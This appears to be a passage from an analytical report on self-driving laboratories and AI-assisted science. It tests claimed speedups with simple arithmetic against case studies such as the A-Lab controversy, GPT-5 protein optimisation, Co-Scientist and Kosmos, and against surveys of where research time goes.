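*The convergent laboratory* describes the combined power of AI reasoning, robots, simulation and other tools as "multiplicative, not additive". The 2023 perspective *Research Acceleration in Self‐Driving Labs* puts the total potential acceleration from robotics, miniaturization, AI and related technologies at 10- to 100-fold. The projection that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite has the same range. Its factors for robotics, algorithmic choice and running around the clock multiply to between 20 and 120. Including process intensification, the redesign of processes to run faster, at its full factor of 100 would raise the upper end to 12,000, so the projected range of 10 to 100 does not come from multiplying all the factors at their maximums.

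If experiments run one after another, the number of days a search takes is

$$D = \frac{N \times t}{h}$$

where $N$ is the number of experiments, $t$ is the hours each one takes and $h$ is the hours the laboratory operates per day. By hand, 60 experiments of four hours each take 30 eight-hour days. Suppose an algorithm cuts the number to 10, robots cut each experiment to two hours, and the laboratory runs all day and night. The search then takes 20 hours. The speedup is 36, which is exactly 6 × 2 × 3.

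The factors multiply because each improvement changes only one term, and does so for every experiment. But robots often speed up only part of an experiment. If the four hours are one hour of handling and three of reaction, doubling the handling speed makes the whole experiment 1.14 times as fast instead of twice as fast, and the product falls from 36 to about 21.

Running around the clock can also increase speed less than the extra hours suggest. A chemist who sets up a 15-hour reaction in the late afternoon and collects the product the next morning already uses the night. If handling takes an hour, the chemist completes one experiment a day and a robot working continuously completes one every 16 hours. The robot is then 1.5 times as fast, even though it runs three times as long as an 8-hour workday.

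An assembly line, by contrast, can produce more per hour when it runs for longer. *The Evolution of Materials Acceleration Platforms* (2021) describes an automated solar-cell line that could finish 72 samples in an eight-hour day and 272 in 24 hours. Tripling the hours gives 3.8 times as many samples, presumably because the line no longer has to fill up each morning. The paper also notes that the step with the longest cycle time limits such a line. Here that step is evaporation, which deposits material on the cells. Evaporating several batches at once would roughly double the output, but doubling the speed of any other step would not change it.

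Two ways of avoiding bad candidates overlap even more. Suppose again that 1% of recipes are good enough and an algorithm needs 15 experiments where random search needs 69, a factor of 4.6. A computer screen that removes 90% of the recipes without losing any good ones raises the good share to 10%, so random search needs only seven experiments. If the algorithm also needs seven, because it has had little time to learn, the combined gain is about 10 instead of 46 (4.6 × 10). This matters for the workflow proposed in *The convergent laboratory*, in which a language model suggests candidates, a simulation filters them and an algorithm chooses among the rest.

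A faster test can also require more experiments if its results are noisier. In catalyst simulations by Fatehi and colleagues, added noise more than tripled the number of cycles, so a test that was three times as fast but added that much noise would make the search slower.

Process intensification is the hardest factor to assess because it depends so much on the material. One platform that Hebenstreit and colleagues describe cut the time for sintering (baking a powder into a solid) from between two and six hours to ten minutes, a 12- to 36-fold speedup for that step. Changing the method may therefore shorten a wait that looks irreducible. But there is no obvious way to speed up a test of whether a material survives years in ordinary air. Canty, Bennett and colleagues, in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs*, note that measurements can take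 anywhere from seconds to years.

Some published speedups already include several of these factors. The mobile robot's ratio of 43 includes continuous running, parallel samples and robotic handling, so multiplying it by 3 for night work would count the nights twice. Speedups also depend on whether time is measured in working hours or elapsed hours. Hebenstreit and colleagues report that a robotic system made a set of 20 compounds in 72 hours, compared with 120 by hand, a speedup of 1.7. If the 120 are working hours, they fill 15 eight-hour days, while the robot could finish in three days of continuous running, so the speedup in elapsed time would be at least five.

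The projected speedup of 10- to 100-fold is therefore possible for a search with short experiments, little unattended waiting and a poor starting method. None of the campaigns here confirms it against a measured manual time, and the one campaign that recorded its ordinary delays had a speedup of only one- to twofold.

### Building, repair and supervision

None of these ratios includes the time it took to get the laboratory working. The mobile robot performed about 6,500 operations in its eight days. To have a 50% chance of doing that many without a failure, a robot must fail less than once in about 9,400 operations. Andrew Cooper, who led the project, told Chemistry World that it took a year to get from several failures a day to running for days at a time. A chemist doing two experiments a day would have finished all 688 in about 16 months. If the year of debugging is included, the first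 campaign took more than 12 months, and the speedup falls from 43 to at most 1.3.

Building these labs is slow partly because teams keep solving the same problems separately. Canty and colleagues describe instruments with poorly documented software, custom code to connect machines from different makers, and grants that fund scientific results instead of equipment. Cooper says adding one instrument to a hardwired system can take a year, which is why his team built a robot that could use instruments designed for people.

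A finished laboratory still needs technicians to restock supplies, recalibrate instruments and repair what breaks. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, a jam or spill at night sends an alert to a graduate student who tries to fix it from bed, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* If the repair has to wait for someone to arrive, a jam at midnight can delay work by nine hours, much like the stalled simulations in Kavalsky's ledger. The same article describes a $1 million automated system for studying cattle microbes that runs with one automation engineer and one microbiologist, so supervision doesn't always require a large team.

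Setup time can outweigh the time saved over the first few campaigns. Suppose a self-driving laboratory takes 24 months to build and cuts each campaign from six months to one. After $n$ campaigns, the team has spent $24 + n$ months instead of $6n$. The two are equal at $n = 4.8$, so the laboratory makes up for its build time during the fifth campaign.

| Campaigns completed | Months by hand | Months including setup | Overall speedup |
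|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 25 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 24 | 28 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 30 | 29 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 60 | 34 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 120 | 44 | 2.7 |

The speedup approaches six only after very many campaigns. If repairs and restocking add a month to each one, the break-even point moves from the fifth campaign to the sixth. It comes much later if the savings are like those in the protein study. If people take nine months, the middle of the estimated range, and the automated campaign takes six, the lab needs eight campaigns, or six years including setup, to make up the time spent on a 24-month setup. If the automated campaign takes two months, which Rapp and colleagues think is achievable, the lab breaks even during the fourth.

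Amodei's forecast covers five to ten years. Over five years, the team in the example could complete 10 campaigns by hand or 36 with the new laboratory, 3.6 times as many. Over ten years, it could complete 20 by hand or 96 with the laboratory, 4.8 times as many. To achieve these gains, the team needs enough worthwhile questions that suit the same equipment. If it changes subject after three campaigns, it may have to rebuild the laboratory before the laboratory has saved any time.

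There are good reasons to expect setup to matter less in future. A team can keep working by hand while engineers build the new laboratory, so that setup takes money and staff but doesn't delay the research. Renting a cloud laboratory avoids most of the construction, and Rapp and colleagues estimate the cost of a 20-round campaign there at only $5,200. Copies of a laboratory should also be quicker to build than the original. *The Evolution of Materials Acceleration Platforms* notes that duplicating an automated facility doubles its throughput at the same quality, whereas training a skilled operator takes years. Estimates of manual time omit that training, just as the reported times for most robot campaigns omit construction. If a shared design cut setup from 24 months to six, the laboratory in the example would make up the setup time during its second campaign.

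## Case reports of AI systems that go beyond tuning a known objective

In the campaigns timed so far, people chose the goal, worked out how to make the samples and decided what to measure before the loop started. Under Amdahl's law, these stages cap the overall speedup unless they get faster too. Since 2023, several teams have reported AI systems that take over part of this work, for example by devising a synthesis, proposing a hypothesis or giving a robot a skill that nobody had programmed.

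### Forty-one new materials, or none

The A-Lab in Berkeley makes inorganic powders, such as metal oxides and phosphates, by mixing ingredients and baking them. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) reported that in 17 days the lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted.

People chose the targets. They started with a database of computed materials, kept the compounds it listed as theoretical and predicted to be stable, and removed those with toxic, radioactive or very rare elements. After further checks, including one for stability in air, 146 candidates remained, and the team picked those whose ingredients were easy to get.

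Software then proposed up to five recipes for each target by analogy with similar compounds in about 24,000 publications, much as a chemist would. Robots mixed the powders, held them at the chosen temperature for four hours, ground up the product and took an eight-minute X-ray scan. Crystals scatter X-rays at angles that depend on how their atoms are arranged, so another program could estimate from the scan how much of the sample was the target. If the target made up half the sample or less, an algorithm suggested new ingredients, using what earlier attempts had shown about which compounds react with each other.

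The system automated two stages that people usually handle, devising the synthesis and identifying the product. Staff still loaded the powders, cleaned sample holders and dealt with faults.

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, objected soon after publication. He then went through the samples one by one with Leslie Schoop of Princeton and others. Their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

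Their main complaint is that many of the database's "new" compounds are ordered versions of materials that chemists already know in disordered form. In a crystal that contains two metals, the metals can alternate in a fixed pattern or share the same positions at random. The database contains only fixed patterns because random ones are hard to compute. One target contained magnesium, nickel and oxygen, and the predicted order would have added a peak to the X-ray pattern at about 21 degrees. That peak was missing, and the rest of the pattern matched a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide that chemists have studied for years. Another product was probably a relative of Naples Yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

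The original paper had classed 36 samples as full successes, including two that needed human help, and seven as partial ones. Leeman and colleagues found errors in the analysis of 35 of the 36. In 24 cases they found no evidence of the predicted atomic order, and in 18 the model fitted the X-ray data very badly. They worked from digitized plots instead of the raw data and don't claim that their own fits are definitive, but these limitations would not easily account for missing peaks.

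Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 with extra data that he said confirmed the syntheses. According to Chemistry World (2024), he accepted that a person could analyze the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do by itself.

In a later *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues explain that "novel" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They reanalyzed the other patterns by hand, confirming 36 of 40 reported successes and calling four inconclusive. They also changed "novel materials" in the title to "inorganic materials".

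| What is counted | Number in 17 days | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| New compounds, as first published | 41 | 2.4 |
| Targets made, after the correction | 36 | 2.1 |
| New materials, according to Leeman and colleagues | 0 | 0 |

The critics seem right about discovery, and the correction more or less concedes this. The two sides remain further apart on identification, partly because they define success differently. The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success. By that standard, software planned and robots carried out the syntheses of 36 fairly varied compounds, which is a real achievement. The work took 353 recipes, 30% of which succeeded.

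The algorithm's learning contributed less than the headline suggests. Thirty of the 36 compounds came from the recipes based on published work, and only six came from recipes that the algorithm improved after a failure. Eleven of the 17 outright failures involved reactions that were too slow. When researchers reground and reheated some of these samples by hand, they obtained two more targets. Regrinding is a standard technique, but the algorithm didn't have it as an option.

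Identifying samples limited the A-Lab more than making them did. The scan takes eight minutes, but the critique appeared in print 99 days after the paper, almost six times the length of the 17-day campaign. If a specialist needed one working day to check each of the 41 claimed compounds, the checks would add about eight weeks to the campaign and cut the rate from 2.4 compounds a day to about 0.6. Faster robots would hardly raise that rate. A wrong identification can also end work on a target too early, because the A-Lab stops once its software identifies most of the sample as the right compound.

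Better software could remove this bottleneck, but it has to account for disorder. Juelsholt (2025), in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, reports that prediction tools still often misclassify known disordered compounds as new ordered ones. Chemists have no program that can check a powder sample the way a proof checker verifies every step of a mathematical proof.

### Twenty-one laser molecules in two months

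Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist, told Chemistry World that the A-Lab's approach seems to work better for molecules than for inorganic solids. Changing a molecule's composition changes its structure and properties in obvious ways, so a machine is less likely to mistake one product for another.

Six teams in five laboratories on three continents searched for organic laser materials, which are carbon-based molecules that amplify light. People set the goal, and AI planning software in the cloud chose the experiments. Robots at different sites made the molecules and measured their optical properties. The software automated some of the coordination between laboratories by passing results between them, so each site could work at its own pace.

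Wiseman (2024), writing for the project's leader, the Acceleration Consortium in Toronto, reports at least 21 top-performing candidates in two months, compared with 10 to 20 in the previous few decades. If "a few decades" means 30 years and the older total is 15, the rate rose about 250-fold, from one candidate every two years to one every three days.

That ratio doesn't measure a speedup of the same work, because nobody spent those 30 years running five laboratories on this one problem, and the new search could build on what earlier chemists had learned about which molecules amplify light. The two months also exclude the time it took to build and connect the laboratories.

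Even so, 21 good molecules is a strong result, and the teams went beyond quick optical tests. They made larger amounts of material in Vancouver and sent it to Japan, where colleagues built devices. The two months don't include that work or publication. The preprint of *Delocalized, Asynchronous, Closed-Loop Discovery of Organic Laser Emitters* (2023) appeared in September 2023 and the journal version in May 2024, a gap of nearly eight months, or about four times as long as the search.

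### Cheaper proteins with GPT-5

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins in a tube, using the contents of broken-up cells (the lysate), DNA that encodes the protein, and a mixture of salts, sugars and other chemicals. The ingredients affect one another, so the best mixture is hard to guess. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, to a cloud laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks.

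People chose the objective, which was to minimize the cost per gram of a green fluorescent protein. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, 78 to a plate with four copies of each, then interpreted the results, wrote notebook entries about them and planned the next round. The laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates in six rounds over six months. Additional tests brought the total to about 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. The cheapest mixture produced the protein for $422 a gram, 40% below the previous record of $698, and its yield was 27% higher.

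Most of this work is still tuning a known objective, though with a huge number of experiments. GPT-5 went further when it proposed ingredients the team hadn't offered it, including ribose, potassium phosphate and cheaper building blocks for RNA. These had all been important in setting the $698 record, and GPT-5 suggested them before the team showed it the paper describing that record. That is decent evidence that the model can form useful biochemical hypotheses, even if it drew on older literature.

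The model also helped improve the measurements. Its early notebook entries recorded that copies of the same mixture gave very different yields, with a typical spread of more than 40%. Ginkgo's staff worked out the fix by changing several stock solutions and testing them by hand, which reduced the median spread per plate to 17%.

GPT-5's share of the saving is hard to determine. After the third round, the staff improved the lysate, switched to a different DNA design, and gave the model internet access, data analysis software, more detailed results and the paper describing the record. The next round was much better, but nobody can tell which changes mattered because they were all made at once.

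A liter of the cheapest mixture cost about $1,280, compared with $1,676 for the old one. Roughly five-sixths of that difference came from using less lysate and DNA, and the standard protocol fixed both amounts for every reaction. If lysate and DNA had cost as much per liter as in the old mixture, the same yield would have cost about $530 a gram, a saving of 24% instead of 40%. Still, the model found chemicals that kept the yield high with less of these expensive ingredients.

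The project also does not provide an acceleration factor, because no other algorithm or person searched for the same target under the same conditions. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that the model needed three rounds and two months to set the record once it had the paper and the tools. Each round took about 20 days on average, although the reactions usually ran for 20 hours. Even with 128 plates in the largest of these rounds, much of the time probably went on preparation, queues and analysis.

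The team repeated the best reactions by hand in larger tubes and confirmed the yield for the green protein. It then tried one of the top mixtures on 12 other proteins. Six appeared clearly on a gel, the usual quick test, and a more sensitive method detected nine. The mixture therefore transfers to some proteins but would need more work for others.

### Systems that propose the hypothesis

Amodei expects AI to supply the insight behind major discoveries, so an AI system that forms hypotheses could matter more for his forecast than anything the A-Lab does.

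*Robin* (2025) describes a group of AI agents that read papers, propose treatments, suggest experiments and analyze the data. Researchers asked it for new drugs for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of vision loss. Robin proposed using a class of drugs called ROCK inhibitors to help the cells behind the retina clear away debris. People did the laboratory work. After several rounds, ripasudil was the most effective of the drugs tested.

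Choosing a biological mechanism clearly goes beyond tuning a recipe. But Robin's choice was a fairly small advance on earlier work, because other researchers had already suggested ROCK inhibitors for the wet form of the disease. The data analysis also depended heavily on prompts written by experts. The result is an effect on cells in a dish. Clinical trials would still have to test whether ripasudil preserves sight, and Robin does nothing to shorten them. The paper's claim that the system is "poised to accelerate" drug discovery is a prediction rather than a measurement of time saved.

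Google's Co-Scientist works in a similar way but puts more effort into ranking ideas. Scientists give it an objective and earlier evidence, and its agents generate hypotheses, compare them in a tournament and rework the better ones. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) reports that the system found existing drugs, and combinations of drugs, that might treat acute myeloid leukemia, and that laboratory tests on cells supported them. The hypotheses also improved in automated evaluations as the system used more computing power, but such evaluations are a weaker test than an experiment.

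The microbiologist José Penadés told the BBC in February 2025 that Co-Scientist had taken two days to reach a hypothesis about how antibiotic resistance spreads that his laboratory had spent about ten years developing and proving. Dividing ten years by two days gives a ratio of more than 1,800, but the ten years include the experiments that proved the hypothesis, and Co-Scientist did none of those. Penadés thought that having the hypothesis at the start would have saved years, which is a much smaller but more useful estimate.

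*New Scientist* also objected that the system had received a 2023 paper from the same laboratory that contained much of the answer. The human team had assumed that the genetic elements it was studying could pick up parts only from viruses infecting the same cell, and the AI's proposal dropped that restriction. Noticing an unnecessary assumption is valuable, and scientists often miss them, but Penadés's team had already chosen the question and found most of the pieces of the answer.

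In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) make the boldest claim about time, that a single run of their system does six months of research. Kosmos does no laboratory work. A user gives it a dataset and a broad objective, and for up to 12 hours it analyzes the data, reads papers and forms hypotheses. In an average run, it reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code.

The six-month figure is an estimate by scientists who collaborated on the project. They looked at what a full run had produced and judged how long the same work would have taken them. Nobody did the work by hand to time it. People are often poor at estimating how long research takes, and a long report on their own subject can easily impress them.

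The volume of work may also inflate the estimate. At 15 minutes per paper, reading 1,500 papers takes 375 hours, or more than nine working weeks. Few scientists would read that many for one question, because they can tell from experience which 50 matter. The mobile robot's 688 experiments raised the same problem.

Independent scientists judged about 79% of the statements in Kosmos's reports to be accurate. The share was about 58% for statements that interpreted or combined results, which are the ones a reader most wants. If a conclusion rests on five statements that each have a 79% chance of being accurate, and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are accurate is about 31%.

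Someone therefore has to check the report. If it contains 100 statements and each takes an hour to verify, the checking takes two and a half weeks. The speedup over six months of work is then about 10, rather than the 180 implied by finishing in one day. A tenfold speedup would still be remarkable, if the six-month figure is right.

Kosmos also starts with data that someone else has collected. The laboratory of Sam Rodriques, one of the scientists behind Kosmos, took six months to trace a failing project to a rubber gasket. A system given only the data from such a project might detect that something was wrong, but it couldn't inspect the dish.

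### Laboratories that acquire their own skills

Most self-driving laboratories can do only what engineers built them to do, and building them can take more time than the first few campaigns save. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can do some of this engineering. The agents, which run on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, build a simulated copy of the laboratory from photographs, model numbers and software connections. They work out which abilities an experiment requires and develop the missing ones in simulation, then on real robots.

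In the main demonstration, people set the goal, approved the plan and prepared the stock solutions. The system wrote 236 commands for a liquid-handling robot, which filled a plate with 96 mixtures for making light-emitting nanocrystals. A robotic arm then carried the plate through 19 steps of moving, sealing and loading, and an instrument measured the light for eight hours. The brightest mixtures were at the highest pH. The experiment was a simple screen whose results were not used to choose further experiments, and nobody presented it as a discovery.

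The engineering is more interesting. Placing a plate in an instrument requires millimeter precision, and cameras alone weren't accurate enough. The agent learned to lower the plate until it detected contact, shift it sideways, and keep lowering it once the force dropped. It also worked out how to open the spring-locked drawer of an instrument designed for human hands. When another experiment needed a holder for vials, the system designed one, printed it in plastic, and installed it with a robot arm.

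Working through each movement by trial and error was too slow for chemistry. The system therefore saved successful sequences as ordinary programs, which run without the AI model unless something unexpected happens. The slow reasoning is then needed only once, so it should add very little to the average time per run if a laboratory repeats the procedure often enough.

The system took about 90 minutes to build a simulated copy of an existing flow-chemistry platform in Amsterdam and a map of 28 fluid channels. After calibration, its predictions of when liquid would reach a sensor were off by less than 1.4 seconds for travel times of five to ten minutes. But the platform was already assembled and documented, so the 90 minutes don't include building a laboratory. An operator also had to help determine the working depth of a needle because the camera images weren't sufficient.

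People were also needed for less predictable problems. Some devices failed without reporting an error, so the agent could not tell whether a step had worked. Agents sometimes disagreed and went back and forth until someone intervened. The larger demonstrations, in which robots carry samples between workstations or take an elevator to another floor, were only simulated. Bai and colleagues did not measure whether the system reduces engineering time and leave that to future work.

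*BioAgent* (2026) provides a first measurement of that kind. Its agents learn laboratory skills from human demonstrations and reuse them in later tasks. The first task required 20 skills and 360 minutes of human participation. The second required 24 skills, but the system reused 17 unchanged, so people helped with only seven and spent 114 minutes.

| | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Skills required | 20 | 24 |
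| Skills learned or revised | 20 | 7 |
| Human time in minutes | 360 | 114 |
| Human time per skill learned or revised | 18 | 16 |

Human time fell by two-thirds, almost entirely because there were fewer skills to teach. Each skill took nearly as long to teach as before, so the saving depends on how similar the next experiment is. These two tasks shared 19 skills, and a laboratory that switched from proteins to ceramics would presumably reuse far fewer. Still, if laboratories can share skills, a new one might start with most of the skills it needs, and setup could take much less time even if teaching never gets faster.

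### From one success to an average

People chose the overall goal in every one of these projects. The systems took over parts of the other stages that usually lie outside the loop, and some performed them well. A forecast also requires an estimate of how much time this saves, but the available comparisons are poor.

| Case | Speed reported | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| A-Lab | About two compounds a day | No manual rate |
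| Organic lasers | 21 candidates in two months | 10 to 20 in a few decades, across a whole field |
| Cell-free proteins | A record in two months | No other search under the same conditions |
| Co-Scientist | A hypothesis in two days | About ten years, including the proof |
| Kosmos | Six months of work in one run | Collaborators' estimates |
| Self-Building Labs | A simulated laboratory in 90 minutes | No manual time |

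None of these case reports compares the system's time with a measured manual time for the same project. Reading hundreds of papers in an afternoon obviously saves some time, but we can't calculate an average speedup from this table, and the largest speedup ratios have the weakest baselines.

A single success is also weak evidence of how often a system succeeds. Suppose an AI system produces a useful hypothesis in one project out of ten, and ten teams try it. There is a 65% chance that at least one team will have a success to publish. Readers would see the same paper if the system worked nine times out of ten. The difference matters to a field because each failure uses up an experiment. If testing a hypothesis takes three months, each success requires an average of two and a half years of testing at the lower rate, compared with a little over three months at the higher one.

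Case reports are much more useful when they include failures. The A-Lab paper lists every target and recipe, so outsiders could dispute it in detail, and the protein team reported both the mixture's good results and its poor results on other proteins. Robin found a promising drug for one eye disease, but one case is not enough to estimate how much faster such systems make drug discovery. That would require giving them, say, 50 diseases chosen in advance, having other teams work on the same diseases without them, and following all the candidates until they succeed or fail.

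## Surveys and records of where research time goes

To convert a laboratory speedup into a project speedup, a forecaster has to know how long the laboratory work took before the speedup, and few research groups keep such records. Hebenstreit and colleagues made the most complete attempt to supply this information for biomedicine. They collected published speedups, applied them to a hypothetical project, and asked eight researchers how long each part of a real project had taken.

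### Twenty speedups from sixteen publications

The review covers papers up to March 2025 and lists 20 speedups, 12 for physical work and eight for cognitive work. Cognitive work here means everything except running experiments, including the wait for a journal's decision. Most of the speedups are either below threefold or well above tenfold, so the model has two levels. At the lower level, AI makes both kinds of work twice as fast. At the upper level, physical work becomes 25 times faster and cognitive work 100 times faster.

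Hebenstreit and colleagues call the upper values conservative because many reported speedups are higher still. That seems generous, given where the high figures come from. Three of the 12 physical speedups come from the protein-engineering campaign of Rapp and colleagues, and only the lowest of these, one- to twofold, describes what actually happened. Two more come from the mobile robot chemist, and both depend on how fast a person would have worked. One other is a projection, and another is an anecdote about a PhD student who repeated years of earlier work in one week on a robotic platform.

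The high cognitive speedups also mix working hours with calendar time. One AI system wrote Wikipedia-style articles in eight minutes, while human editors report taking 10 to 40 hours, a ratio of 75 to 300. Another system finished a cycle of purely computational research in about eight hours instead of 7 to 14 weeks, a ratio of 150 to 300. The ratio for articles counts only working hours, but the ratio for research also includes nights and weekends. Counting only 40 hours per week would reduce the research ratio to between 35 and 70.

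Emerald Cloud Lab, a company that rents out automated laboratories, claims to produce publishable data 90 times faster, in 24 hours instead of three months. It also reports that the average time to publication fell from 1.96 years to one year, a speedup of about 2. If nothing else about the projects changed, Amdahl's law implies that producing data used to take about half of the total time. The company is reporting on its own service, but hardly anyone else has published speedups for both a single stage and the whole project.

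### A 36-month project

The hypothetical project has 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of physical work. Three of the physical months cannot be shortened. The model divides the other 33 months by the relevant speedups and adds the three months back. The table gives the resulting project length in months, with the overall speedup in brackets.

| | Physical work unchanged | 2 times faster | 25 times faster |
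|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work unchanged | 36 | 31.5 (1.1) | 27.4 (1.3) |
| Cognitive work 2 times faster | 24 (1.5) | 19.5 (1.8) | 15.4 (2.3) |
| Cognitive work 100 times faster | 12.2 (2.9) | 7.7 (4.7) | 3.6 (10) |

The top right cell describes an otherwise ordinary project with an excellent self-driving laboratory, whose robots work 25 times as fast as people. The project finishes 1.3 times as fast. If the robots were only six times as fast as people, the project would take 28.5 months, and the overall speedup would still round to 1.3.

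The same robots speed up the project much more once the other work is fast. In the bottom row, they cut it from 12.2 months to 3.6, a further 3.4-fold speedup. Laboratory automation should therefore matter more to a forecaster who expects AI to do most of the thinking.

The bottom right cell gives a tenfold speedup, the same as in Amodei's forecast. This result depends heavily on the three irreducible months, which by then make up 83% of the project. With one irreducible month out of the same 12, the overall speedup would be about 21. With six, it would be 5.6, and a single experiment that follows mice for half a year would take all six. Hebenstreit and colleagues chose three months as an illustration, so their model shows that a tenfold speedup is possible for some projects but not that it is typical.

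The model also leaves out the reduction in the number of experiments, which is the best-measured benefit of a closed loop. Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately excluded this reduction and the replacement of experiments by simulations because they wanted to estimate how far AI can accelerate current methods. If an algorithm halved the number of rounds of cell growth, the three months could become one and a half.

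### What eight researchers remembered

Each of the eight researchers had led or coordinated a biomedical project that ended in a paper in a prominent journal, such as *Nature* or *Immunity*. Their projects took 36 to 118 months, with an average of 72, twice as long as the hypothetical project. Cognitive work took 73% of the time. The researchers also judged whether the upper-level speedups would have been plausible for their own project if highly capable AI had been in universal use.

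| Task | Average months | Share of project | Called the upper speedup too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running experiments | 19.9 | 27% | 7 of 8 |
| Publication process | 13.6 | 19% | 3 of 8 |
| Data analysis | 12.4 | 17% | 3 of 8 |
| Writing the manuscript | 7.1 | 10% | 2 of 8 |
| Interpreting results | 5.9 | 8% | 5 of 8 |
| Designing experiments | 4.6 | 6% | 7 of 7 |
| Forming ideas and hypotheses | 3.8 | 5% | 7 of 8 |
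| Reading and weighing the literature | 2.9 | 4% | 5 of 8 |
| Ethical approval and permits | 2.3 | 3% | 1 of 7 |

Running experiments took between 17% and 34% of the time in each of the eight projects, so making experiments six times faster would have sped up each project overall by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.4. The sample is tiny, but this result would not change much unless other projects spend far more of their time in the laboratory, as some in materials science probably do.

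The 73% for cognitive work includes almost 14 months for publication, most of which is presumably spent waiting. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite one study in which peer review took 17 weeks and another in which a reviewer spent about six hours per round. AI could do six hours of reading in a few minutes, but that saves little time if the manuscript still waits three months to be read. If publication took as long as before and all the other work took no time, the average project would be 5.3 times as fast.

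Researchers can avoid some of this wait by posting a preprint. If the project ends when the preprint appears, the laboratory's share of project time rises from 27% to about 34%, and sixfold faster experiments give an overall speedup of 1.4 instead of 1.3.

Seven of the eight researchers thought a 25-fold speedup in running experiments was too high. One pointed out that drawing blood from 200 people takes a definite amount of time, and another had to measure an effect three months after a treatment. These are good reasons to doubt a uniform 25-fold speedup. But the survey did not ask for another number, so a researcher who answered "too high" could have expected a 20-fold speedup or a twofold one. Nearly all of the researchers were also skeptical of the speedup for hypotheses, the stage at which Amodei expects AI to contribute most.

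The timelines are also less exact than they look in the table. The researchers were recalling work that in some cases had begun many years earlier. In all eight answers, the times for the nine tasks add up exactly to the length of the project, which leaves no room for overlap, such as analyzing data while another experiment was running. The researchers had all published in leading journals, so their projects were successful and probably longer than most.

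All eight agreed on one limit, the scientific community's ability to absorb the change. Two called it moderate, four major and two crucial. No entry in the table covers this limit because it arises after publication, when other scientists have to read, believe and build on the result.

### Hours of work

The hours people put into a project differ from its elapsed time. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) compares 207,000 research sessions with estimates of how scientists divide their hours. Scientists spend an estimated 28.6% of research time gathering data, 27.6% analyzing it and 7.1% on ideas and hypotheses, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Writing and communication take another 16.0%.

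The 28.6% is close to the 27% that the eight researchers spent running experiments, and with sixfold faster data gathering it also gives an overall speedup of 1.3. The agreement is only modest support, since some data gathering happens online and the figure covers all sciences. According to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, the estimates come from SciNet rather than from diaries. SciNet is a dataset of 7,262 research tasks that its creators built with a language model and checked against published papers and laboratory protocols.

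SciNet also reports that researchers spend 63.4% of their working time on tasks other than research, such as teaching and reviewing. If that is right, someone who works 40 hours a week has fewer than 15 hours for research, and AI that handled administrative work could speed up a project without doing any of the science.

The Anthropic study, whose lead authors include Benjamin Jones, also uses an economic model to estimate what these shares imply for research output. In statistics and computer science, current AI capabilities would roughly double output, and full automation of every non-physical step would multiply it by up to 15 or 16. The study presents these estimates as scenarios based on assumptions, not as forecasts. Because both fields involve very little physical work, the estimates provide almost no evidence about chemistry or medicine.

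The time a task takes is also a poor measure of its importance. In the study's survey, 528 scientists, most of them active AI users in the life and health sciences, ranked ideas and hypotheses first for their effect on research results, even though this work takes only 7.1% of research time. Making it instantaneous would speed up a project by a factor of 1.08, but a better idea could make the whole project unnecessary.

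### What scientists say AI saves them

The largest survey of time saved is in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) at Google, Google DeepMind, MIT FutureTech and other institutions. The 637 scientists surveyed, in the United States and Britain, reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average by using AI, and they put most of that time back into research. Nearly half use AI every day.

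Seven hours is a large saving for a tool that most of these scientists have used for only a few years. Doing 40 hours of work in 33 is a speedup of 1.2. But lead author Mihai Codreanu told Hall (2026, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*) that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of the saved time verifying what the AI produced, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours do not already account for checking, a scientist who spends a quarter of them on it saves a little over five hours, and the speedup is 1.15.

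About 41% of the scientists said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said that it had shrunk. About 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years toward later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection.

A backlog grows when ideas arrive faster than a laboratory can test them. Suppose a group used to have eight ideas a month and test all eight. With AI it has 12 ideas but still tests eight, so the backlog grows by four every month. Faster experiments would raise output immediately, up to 12 a month. On this reading, the survey supports investment in self-driving laboratories because testing now limits output.

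The additional ideas may also be worse. If the group would once have dismissed the four extra hypotheses after a short discussion, testing them faster adds little. The survey did not measure the quality of the hypotheses, and the scientists reported a shift toward safer questions.

Existing robots could clear only part of the backlog. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automation still works mostly for certain chemistry experiments and is much harder with animals. Codreanu likewise told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that tasks AI may not yet be good at still constrain discovery.

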